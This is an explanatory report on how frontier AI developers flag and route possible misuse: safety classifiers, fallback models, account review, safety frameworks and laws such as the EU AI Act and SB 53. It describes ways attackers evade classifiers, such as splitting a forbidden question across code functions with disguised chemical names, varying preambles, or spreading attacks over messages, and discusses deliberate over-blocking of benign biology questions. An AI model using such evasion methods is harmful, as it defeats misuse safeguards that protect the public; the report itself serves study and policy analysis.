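# How frontier AI developers are expected to classify and route requests flagged as misuse

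## What happens when a user's request is flagged as possible misuse?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law that regulates these developers sets its own threshold for which companies count. Their models can write and repair software, explain laboratory methods and work through long tasks with little supervision. A criminal can use the same abilities to break into computers or, in the worst case, to make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers therefore run safety classifiers alongside their models. A safety classifier is an automated system, usually smaller than the model it monitors, that checks the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags possible misuse.

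A flagged request usually goes through further checks, and the outcome can range from a normal answer to a closed account. OpenAI tells users in a June 2026 help page that a safety notice does not in itself mean they have broken its usage policies.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

A user might give a coding assistant a program and ask it to look for exploitable flaws. A programmer about to release the software needs to know the flaws to fix them, but someone who has stolen the code could use the same information to break in. Such work is dual-use, meaning that it serves both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page dating from around the time of its early-2026 model GPT-5.3-Codex, lists malware analysis, vulnerability research and penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's consent to test its security) among dual-use techniques.

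*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses almost this request to show how a request can move by degrees from defence to attack. If the user asks only for syntax errors, the answer is of no use to an attacker. A scan for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common security flaws in web applications, makes what the paper calls a minimal contribution to an attack. If the user adds "write an exploit", meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw, the model does the main technical work. If the user also asks the assistant to find vulnerable targets with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and run the exploit against them, very little remains for the attacker to do. The user in this example asked only for the scan.

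A user's explanation of what a scan is for does not reliably show whether the request is misuse, because it comes from the person whose honesty is in doubt. A thief can type "this is my own code" as easily as the owner can, and many owners give no explanation. Linder and colleagues gave three frontier models two requests for identical actions: search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them, and wipe the logs. The requests differed only in their preamble, but all three models refused one and carried out the other.

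Linder and colleagues propose judging the technical content instead. They rate how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise it would otherwise take, how far the answer helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. These ratings separate some requests that look alike. A script that starts automatically when someone logs in to Windows is routine administration, while a script that does the same on a Cisco Meraki network device is requested less often, takes more skill to write and is more useful to an intruder. Linder and colleagues concede that experienced professionals sometimes rated the same prompt differently, and that rating a prompt in isolation doesn't account for earlier prompts.

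Developers can classify requests at the extremes by content alone. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* identifies a class of "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, which almost always serves malicious ends and has little or no defensive application. For the many requests in between, developers have turned to checking who is asking, through trusted access programmes that give vetted users capabilities blocked for the public.

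### From the model's own refusal to a review of the account

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, describes three layers of defence against cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around the model, and offline detection afterwards. The layers do not always act in that order, since a classifier can stop a request before the model writes anything.

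Developers train models to refuse misuse by writing a policy and training on examples that follow from it, some written by people and some generated by machine. Anthropic lets every user of its generally available models scan their own source code for vulnerabilities, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026. A model that has learned the policy well will carry out that scan, but it should decline if the user then asks for help with, say, stealing credentials. The boundary can also depend on the user. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, and for those accounts the model refuses most of the dual-use work it would otherwise do.

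The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit body backed by leading AI developers, notes that safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities, so a rephrased request may succeed where a blunt one failed. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Enough requests still succeed to explain why developers put further checks around the model.

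Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that, on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, automated checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. In the example, the flag may therefore come from a fragment of the program rather than from the wording of the request.

Checking every message carefully would take a lot of computation, so developers first screen messages with a check that takes less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tiers. The first is a fast classifier that checks only whether the conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. A request to find exploitable flaws does, so it goes to the second tier, a model trained to reason about safety policy. This model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it counts as high-risk. *Constitutional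 Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, in which the first classifier passed about a tenth of traffic to the second. A mistaken flag at the first tier does little harm, because the system escalates the exchange without refusing it.

The checks that need the least computation use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. A simple classifier trained on these, called a linear probe, adds almost no delay because the model has already computed them. However, according to the Frontier Model Forum, developers generally have to retrain probes for every new model.

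An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. This is useful because an innocent question can have a dangerous answer. For example, "Check this program for flaws" might produce a list of repairs or a working exploit, and only the output shows which. OpenAI uses activation classifiers in higher-risk settings. When the model's internal patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then either resumes the answer or stops it for good. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 users saw a message about additional safety checks and, if the answer was blocked, the line "This content can't be shown".

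Checking inputs and outputs separately can miss some attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could scatter a forbidden question across the functions of a codebase, have the model reassemble it, and ask for the answer in disguise, for example with chemicals renamed as food flavourings. Neither the input nor the output then looks harmful on its own. Their exchange classifier addresses this by reading each output together with the input that prompted it. They tested it on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results do not carry over directly to cyberattacks, but users submit the same sort of code for security checks as the attackers used to hide the question.

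Developers also review accounts over time, because an attacker who knows about these checks can spread an attack across messages that each look harmless. The attacker might ask for a list of flaws one day, an explanation of one flaw the next, and a test script the day after. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run largely through an AI model and disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, as a case where small requests added up to a serious attack. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together to find conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. Repeated attempts to chain exploits, or combine several flaws into one working attack, count against an account.

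OpenAI says that sending many requests its systems flag as risky can lead to temporary extra checks on everything an account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including requests unrelated to security or biology. A security consultant could send a similar volume of such requests in an ordinary week.

### What each response costs

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists three responses to activity that looks unsafe: blocking the output, routing the prompt to a safer or less capable model, and escalating the case for enforcement. The second is fallback, which means answering a flagged request with a less capable model than the one the user chose. A developer can also answer normally, refuse, or send the request to human review. These six responses affect a legitimate user very differently from someone attempting misuse.

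| Response | Cost to an honest user | Cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | None, or a short wait for a second check | None, unless a later review catches the pattern |
| Refusal by the model | Time spent rewording or explaining | Slight: the refusal shows where the line is, and another attempt is cheap |
| Block by a separate system | The answer disappears, sometimes halfway through | A second barrier, which a trick that fools the model may not get past |
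| Fallback | A weaker answer, perhaps with flaws missed | Loss of the stronger model's skill, though the weaker one may still help |
| Human review | Delay, and a stranger may read confidential code | A reviewer may see through a story that the software accepted |
| Account restriction | Loss of access, possibly for unrelated work too | Loss of the account; a new one is easy to open where the developer does not verify identity |

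Mild responses barely slow a determined attacker, but severe ones do real damage when applied to the wrong person. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". It lets businesses that build products on its models label each end user's traffic, so that it can restrict one person instead of the whole product. Human review is the best suited to ambiguous cases but the hardest to scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum, authorised employees review flagged content in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service when the automated system's confidence is too low or the context is complex.

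Developers can also intervene more gently. In 2025, Anthropic described how it could respond to a suspected attempt to produce spam or malware by adding to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The model still answers, but differently. A safeguard is silent if the developer blocks, reroutes or weakens an answer without telling the user. An honest user who asks for a security check may then get a poor one without realizing it.

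OpenAI also runs a separate monitor for misalignment, meaning an AI agent acting outside its instructions. This monitor can pause a task too, and users may find it hard to tell such a pause from one caused by a misuse flag.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A false positive is a benign request that the classifier flags, such as the programmer's request to scan her own software. A false negative is a harmful request that it does not flag, such as the thief's request to scan the stolen copy. False negatives lower recall, the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and false positives lower precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. A classifier that flagged every request would have perfect recall but very low precision.

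Developers usually balance missed attacks against blocked legitimate work by adjusting a threshold, the score at which the system treats a request as suspect. Lowering it catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate work. Some developers go further and deliberately block requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. For a user whose benign request is blocked, the result is the same as any other false positive. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, a guide on Anthropic's developer site, describe the safeguards on the model Claude Fable 5 as "deliberately conservative".

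Both measures are harder to establish for dual-use requests than their definitions suggest, because counting errors requires knowing which requests were harmful. For the security scan, that depends on what the user did with the answer, which the developer can rarely see. How accurate a classifier must be, and how the rarity of real attacks affects its precision, are separate questions.

### Where the expectations come from

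The technology does not determine where to set the threshold or what to tell the user. Expectations about both come from three sources, which differ mainly in the consequences for a developer that ignores them.

Binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act, creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce with penalties. One such duty is to report serious incidents, meaning harm or near misses as the particular law defines them. Voluntary commitments are promises that a company makes, alone or jointly with others. Breaking one may damage the company's reputation but have few other consequences, unless a statute or contract makes the promise enforceable. Official and industry guidance describes good practice but is not binding. One example is the Frontier Model Forum's work on safeguards, which describes what member companies do or are trying out and notes that not every method suits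 every model.

The most important voluntary document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards they require. Under most frameworks, the developer first tests whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity that includes models able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

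These levels affect how individual requests are handled. When OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, the framework required additional safeguards, and the company began sending suspicious traffic to an older model. A programmer who submitted the same code for the same check could get an answer from a different model because of a decision about what other people might be able to do with GPT-5.3-Codex.

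A system card is a developer's own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published with the model. It is the main public record of how the classifiers work. In the safeguards chapter of Astra's card, OpenAI summarizes an internal report and withholds details that could help attackers. Some of the card's evidence comes from outside testers, including the security company Irregular, where most of Linder's co-authors work. OpenAI amended the card three times after publishing it, on 9, 22 and 29 September 2026, the first time within a week of release.

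## What have developers promised in their safety frameworks and joint commitments?

Developers make most of their public promises about misuse in their safety frameworks. They usually promise to have adequate safeguards in place once a model becomes dangerous enough, but they decide for themselves what counts as adequate. Anthropic makes a more specific commitment to use classifiers of at least a certain strength for biological and chemical weapons. However, it does not promise a particular recall or precision, or promise to tell users when a classifier flags their requests.

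### The point at which safeguards become necessary

Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, after METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, proposed the idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. All twelve contain deployment mitigations, the measures that stop people from misusing a released model's dangerous capabilities. Safety classifiers are one such measure. Nine frameworks define capability thresholds, and nine set conditions under which the company would halt a deployment.

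The table compares what seven developers treat as dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons and what they promise to do about it. Anthropic's entry comes from the July 2026 version of its policy, and the others come from the versions METR compared.

| Framework | Chemical or biological help that matters | What the developer undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, with access controls and continual jailbreak testing |
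| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Have "robust and effective safeguards" before deployment |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | "Uplift level 1": help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Apply mitigations, since without them a model at this level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm |
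| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Help that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, such as small, low-skilled groups completing complex laboratory work | Stop development if a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Four levels; "high" includes meaningful help for a medium-skilled person with a known threat | Use the level to decide on appropriate mitigations and deployment |
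| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Ability to guide malicious actors in developing weapons | Apply "appropriate safeguards" |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including help with these weapons, measured against numerical thresholds | Thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" |

Developers with similar models could reach different conclusions under these definitions, so one company might apply a strict classifier to a biology question while another applies none. OpenAI compares a model's help with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether the model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. A model might therefore fall below Meta's threshold because a rival already offers the same help, even though the help is just as dangerous.

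Crossing a threshold also doesn't determine which safeguards the developer will use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), OpenAI's framework gives only illustrative examples of safeguards against malicious users and ways of assessing how well they work. The institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, contrasts these examples with the safeguards OpenAI deployed for GPT-5, which the company treated as High for biological and chemical risk. Those safeguards included training in refusals and safe partial answers, real-time classifiers, enforcement against accounts, and identifiers for business customers' end users. OpenAI could presumably replace one of these measures without breaking the framework, as long as it still judged that the remaining safeguards reduced the risk enough.

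### What Anthropic promises about classifiers

Anthropic published a plan for a classifier system in October 2024, before it had to use one. The plan, which Anthropic called non-binding, had four layers of protection for models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would vet partners who needed looser safeguards, run classifiers in real time, follow them with slower checks, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks, mainly by retraining the classifiers.

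The policy itself was more general. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, ASL-3, whose deployment standard then required models to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The Future of Life Institute objected that the standard's requirements, including monitoring, red-teaming (having testers attack the system) and rapid repair, were high-level outcomes without measurable protocols.

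Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a more concrete commitment about models that can significantly help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for these models. The protections include "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the system that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules. Anthropic may change the specifics, but it commits to keeping the measures at least as robust over time and to publishing updates.

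Anthropic lists red-teaming, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses) and threat intelligence as ways to keep track of jailbreaks. It discusses enforcement mainly in its recommendations for the whole industry, where it says developers will probably need restrictions on model behaviour, measures for quickly detecting and acting on violations of their usage policies, or both. The policy does not set out a sequence of warnings, suspensions and bans, and it does not mention recall, precision or notice to users.

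Anthropic has promised not to let its defences against attackers weaken, and it unusually uses an earlier product, its original classifiers, as the standard. Outsiders have something to compare with because Anthropic has published research on those classifiers, but the comparison covers only robustness. Anthropic has made no matching promise to limit false positives. A classifier that blocked every question about biology would be at least as robust as the original and would therefore meet the commitment in full.

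Anthropic gives a fuller account of enforcement on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about how it meets its voluntary commitments. In the version of 23 July 2026, it reports that it investigates abuse across several accounts, compares patterns of use with outside data on threats, steers the model away from harmful answers, and can restrict or remove accounts in real time. On child safety, it says it may automatically modify a request or issue warnings and strikes before a ban. Anthropic describes these tools but does not commit to using a particular one in a particular case.

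The thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, but not cyberattacks. For a programmer who asks Claude to look for exploitable flaws, the relevant document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, a Californian law. According to Anthropic, the framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control over them. It sorts model capabilities into tiers and sets out Anthropic's approach to mitigation and to safety incidents. By July 2026, Anthropic also listed harmful manipulation among the risks.

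### From the CB-1 threshold to a flagged question

The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how a threshold in a framework leads to a safeguard that users notice. In its system cards, Anthropic calls the threshold for non-novel weapons CB-1. A model crosses it if it could significantly help certain individuals or groups to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's policy gives the example of people with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

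A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model would cross it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist whose expertise only a few hundred people in the world have, and if the team could carry the work from design through to dissemination.

Anthropic first tests the model without its safeguards to find out what it can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, reports chemical tests and both human-run and automated biological tests. Anthropic explains in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its staff have to weigh the results.

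Mythos 5 was judged to count as having CB-1 capabilities but not to have reached CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The CB-1 finding triggers the ASL-3 protections. For Fable 5, these include classifiers that Anthropic has deployed with all its recent frontier models to block harmful chemical and biological use. They are meant to stop requests such as one for help producing a known nerve agent.

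Anthropic then added a further set of classifiers, which it describes as novel safeguards. They trigger on *topics* in biology and chemistry, as well as on cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work that would accelerate frontier AI development. Flagged requests fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, a student's ordinary question about growing cells could easily have triggered one of these classifiers. In a later post on improving the biology safeguards, Anthropic said it had intentionally released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

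Anthropic chose to widen its safeguards by sending most biology questions to a weaker model. Its policy requires it to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections at CB-1, which it could have done with the existing blocking classifiers. A reader could not have predicted the change from the policy alone.

The last element of the ASL-3 protections is an exemption for trusted users. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered that version only to a few vetted partners, starting with organisations that defend critical software.

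Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, met CB-1 but not CB-2. It kept the earlier biological safeguards on Fable 5.1.

If a later model crossed CB-2, the policy would have Anthropic apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a larger set of uses. Anthropic would also identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them early. More requests would probably set off a classifier, but the company's plan does not require the classifier to be harder to defeat. For the same threshold, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard to the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

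### What companies have promised together

Sixteen companies made the most important joint promise about frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and mitigating severe risks. Four more companies had joined by the end of 2025, and by then METR could find twelve published frameworks. The commitments created an expectation that leading developers would have a framework, but they left each company to set its own thresholds and choose its own safeguards, which is why the definitions in the table vary so much.

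On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic matches its practices to specific commitments. It cites the Seoul commitments for identifying, assessing and sharing information about risks. For monitoring after release, including updates to its classifiers, it instead cites the Trusted Tech Alliance and the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI.

The commitments that Anthropic's hub lists for classifiers, investigations and account restrictions are narrower still. They are the Safety by Design principles of the child-protection organisation Thorn, the Munich Accord on elections, and the Christchurch Call against terrorist and violent extremist content. This is one signatory's reading of its obligations, and another company might link commitments to these measures differently. It does suggest that joint promises are most closely tied to how developers handle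 individual users when the harm is specific and long familiar to internet companies. Each developer decides the details for weapons and cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on safeguards adds no obligations to these promises, but the Forum gives its members a channel for sharing information about threats. Anthropic, a founding member, reports that the Forum announced plans in 2026 to extend this sharing to a broader range of organisations outside its membership.

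### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to grade the frameworks. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria to score the same twelve companies that METR compared. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting passages and a suggestion for improvement.

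Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another.

Classifiers are graded under risk treatment, where the median score was 21 per cent and the best practices combined would score 54 per cent. Risk treatment also covers protecting a model from theft, producing positive evidence that it is safe, and continuous monitoring. A company with strong promises on classifiers could therefore still score poorly if it neglected the other safeguards.

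Stelling and colleagues want frameworks to contain pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the danger and one for how well the safeguard works. In a hypothetical example, a company might commit that if novices using its model pass a certain laboratory test, it will not release the model until its classifier catches 99 per cent of a fixed set of harmful requests. Anyone with the results could then check whether the company had kept its word. Anthropic's commitment to match its first Constitutional Classifiers is a step in this direction because it ties a level of danger to a level of protection, but it doesn't express that protection as a number.

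The study's other main criticism is how much discretion companies keep. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and they often promise to develop mitigations without specifying them. The Amazon and xAI wording in the table above includes examples of both. Such language makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to establish afterwards that it broke a promise.

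Anthropic says it found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about the safety of its systems. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain. The case for discretion is more convincing for capabilities that nobody has seen yet than for classifiers, which companies already run and can measure against test sets.

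The grades have limits. They measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5, for example, were more definite than its framework. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality, and acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective. They based their criteria on an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so a company that disagrees with that proposal won't accept its grade. They also suggest that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The study appeared two months before Anthropic, which had the highest score, rewrote its policy.

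### What a company can change on its own

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level.

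Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

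Anthropic still promises to delay some models, but under narrower conditions than before. It will hold back a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or if every relevant competitor can make such an argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. The policy defines "highly capable" by the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that had crossed only CB-1 would not qualify. If the biological classifiers on such a model fell below the promised standard, Anthropic would be breaking its commitment to maintain them, but these clauses would not require it to withdraw the model. In April 2026, after readers found the new text unclear, Anthropic added that it can still pause voluntarily.

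Anthropic could make all these changes without anyone else's permission. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic must publish the new text and a record of the changes by the day it takes effect. Users and governments have no vote and no guaranteed advance notice. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the later amendments were small, but Anthropic could use the same procedure to drop its commitment on classifiers.

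Some checks make it harder for developers to weaken their commitments unnoticed. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the safeguards on its models and how effective they are. It must track any noteworthy departure from that description and report it, generally in a later report. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were good. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and argued that outsiders cannot tell sensible adaptation from backsliding unless companies publish their changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes both, so readers can see exactly what it gave up in February and why, although they have little power to change it.

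The rules for routing individual requests can change faster than any safety framework. Anthropic published the Fable 5 system card on 9 June 2026. Within two days, it had changed the safeguard against frontier AI development so that it triggered fallback to an Opus model, and had edited the card to match, without having to amend its Responsible Scaling Policy.

SB 53 partly limits this freedom by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Anthropic welcomed the law partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning such commitments as competition intensified. However, Anthropic has designated its Frontier Compliance Framework for compliance with the law, and still describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the promise about Constitutional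 Classifiers, as voluntary.

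## What do laws require, and who enforces them?

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require frontier developers to guard against severe misuse, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. Under each law, a developer must have safeguards and describe them in writing. None sets a minimum recall or precision for a safety classifier, and the two American laws do not mention classifiers. China, by contrast, uses numerical refusal tests.

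The laws identify frontier developers mainly by the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to fall under the strictest rules. The American threshold is ten times higher, and only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework.

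| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer detect misuse? | It must reduce severe risks and monitor the model after release, by methods it chooses | It must publish how it handles catastrophic risks, and then do what it published | Much as in California |
| Are classifiers named? | Filtering of inputs and outputs appears as one example | No | No |
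| Is any accuracy set? | No | No | No |
| Highest penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces? | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The state Attorney General | The state Attorney General, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |

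### From Article 55 to the filtering of requests

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against intruders. Any obligation to check users' requests has to come from the duty to mitigate risks, and the article doesn't specify how to mitigate them.

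The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides the detail. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, concerns Article 55. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The entry on cyberattacks mentions automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to check her software for exploitable flaws is relying on automated vulnerability discovery.

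For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and may release the model only if it decides the risk is acceptable. This decision must allow for the chance that safeguards will fail, for instance because users find ways around them. The Code calls this allowance a "safety margin". It applies to the release decision and does not require anyone to block benign requests.

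Measure 5.1 comes closest to a rule on classifiers. It requires signatories to adopt safety mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. Its eight examples of mitigations include training the model to refuse, staging access (such as through a trusted access programme), and monitoring and filtering the model's inputs or outputs, which is what a safety classifier does.

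The chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, so the measure makes robustness against jailbreaks compulsory, while filtering is only an example. A developer could in principle comply without any classifier if it showed that the model's own refusals withstood attacks. That would be hard to show at present for cyber misuse, since some jailbreaks still get past even GPT-6 Astra's refusals.

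How robust is "sufficiently robust"? The glossary gives three related standards but no figure:

- An *appropriate* measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it follows common practice or goes beyond it.
- *Best practice* is what providers of these models accept as working best at a given time.
- The *state of the art* is the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.

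The Code requires only that safeguards be appropriate, though its opening principles add that this will often mean at least state of the art. Its rule for testing safeguards is stricter, since signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques. They must also consider how far the safeguards work as planned, how far people have already got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

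A standard of this kind rises as the technology improves, without anyone having to amend the law. If one developer publishes a classifier that catches more attacks with fewer false alarms, its competitors will find it harder to defend an older one. If the Code had set a percentage in 2025, that figure might be too lenient by now. The disadvantage is that a developer can't know in advance what recall will satisfy the regulator, and the regulator has no fixed figure to cite if it thinks a classifier is too weak.

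The chapter gives much less attention to false positives. One of its opening principles encourages targeted methods that reduce a risk while keeping a model's benefits, such as improving biosecurity "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that this takes more technical effort. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which fits poorly with this principle, but none of the chapter's measures forbids it. The chapter also gives wrongly blocked users no way to complain. By contrast, the Code's copyright chapter requires signatories to name a contact point for copyright holders and deal with their complaints fairly and promptly, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

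### Monitoring after release and reporting to the AI Office

Signatories must keep monitoring a model once it is on the market, including in any of their own products that run on it, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The aim is to learn whether the risk is still acceptable, so the duty concerns the model's overall effects more than individual offenders. Signatories must consider a list of methods that includes gathering user feedback, running bug bounties, watching public forums and known malware for signs of the model's use, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and collecting information about breaches of the usage rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing account reviews could supply much of this information.

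Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. Evaluators can compare that version with the one that has more safeguards to measure how much the safeguards reduce the help an attacker gets. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

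The developer sends the AI Office the results in a Model Report, normally by the day the model goes on the market. The report must describe every safety mitigation, how it satisfies Measure 5.1, and its limitations. It must also include all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks. A developer that had measured its classifier's recall in these tests would therefore probably have to report the figure. The developer must update the report if new evidence seriously undermines its case for releasing the model, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions.

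The public sees far less, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Under the Code, a biologist could not demand to know how often a classifier flags harmless questions, even if the AI Office already had the figure.

### What signing the Code changes

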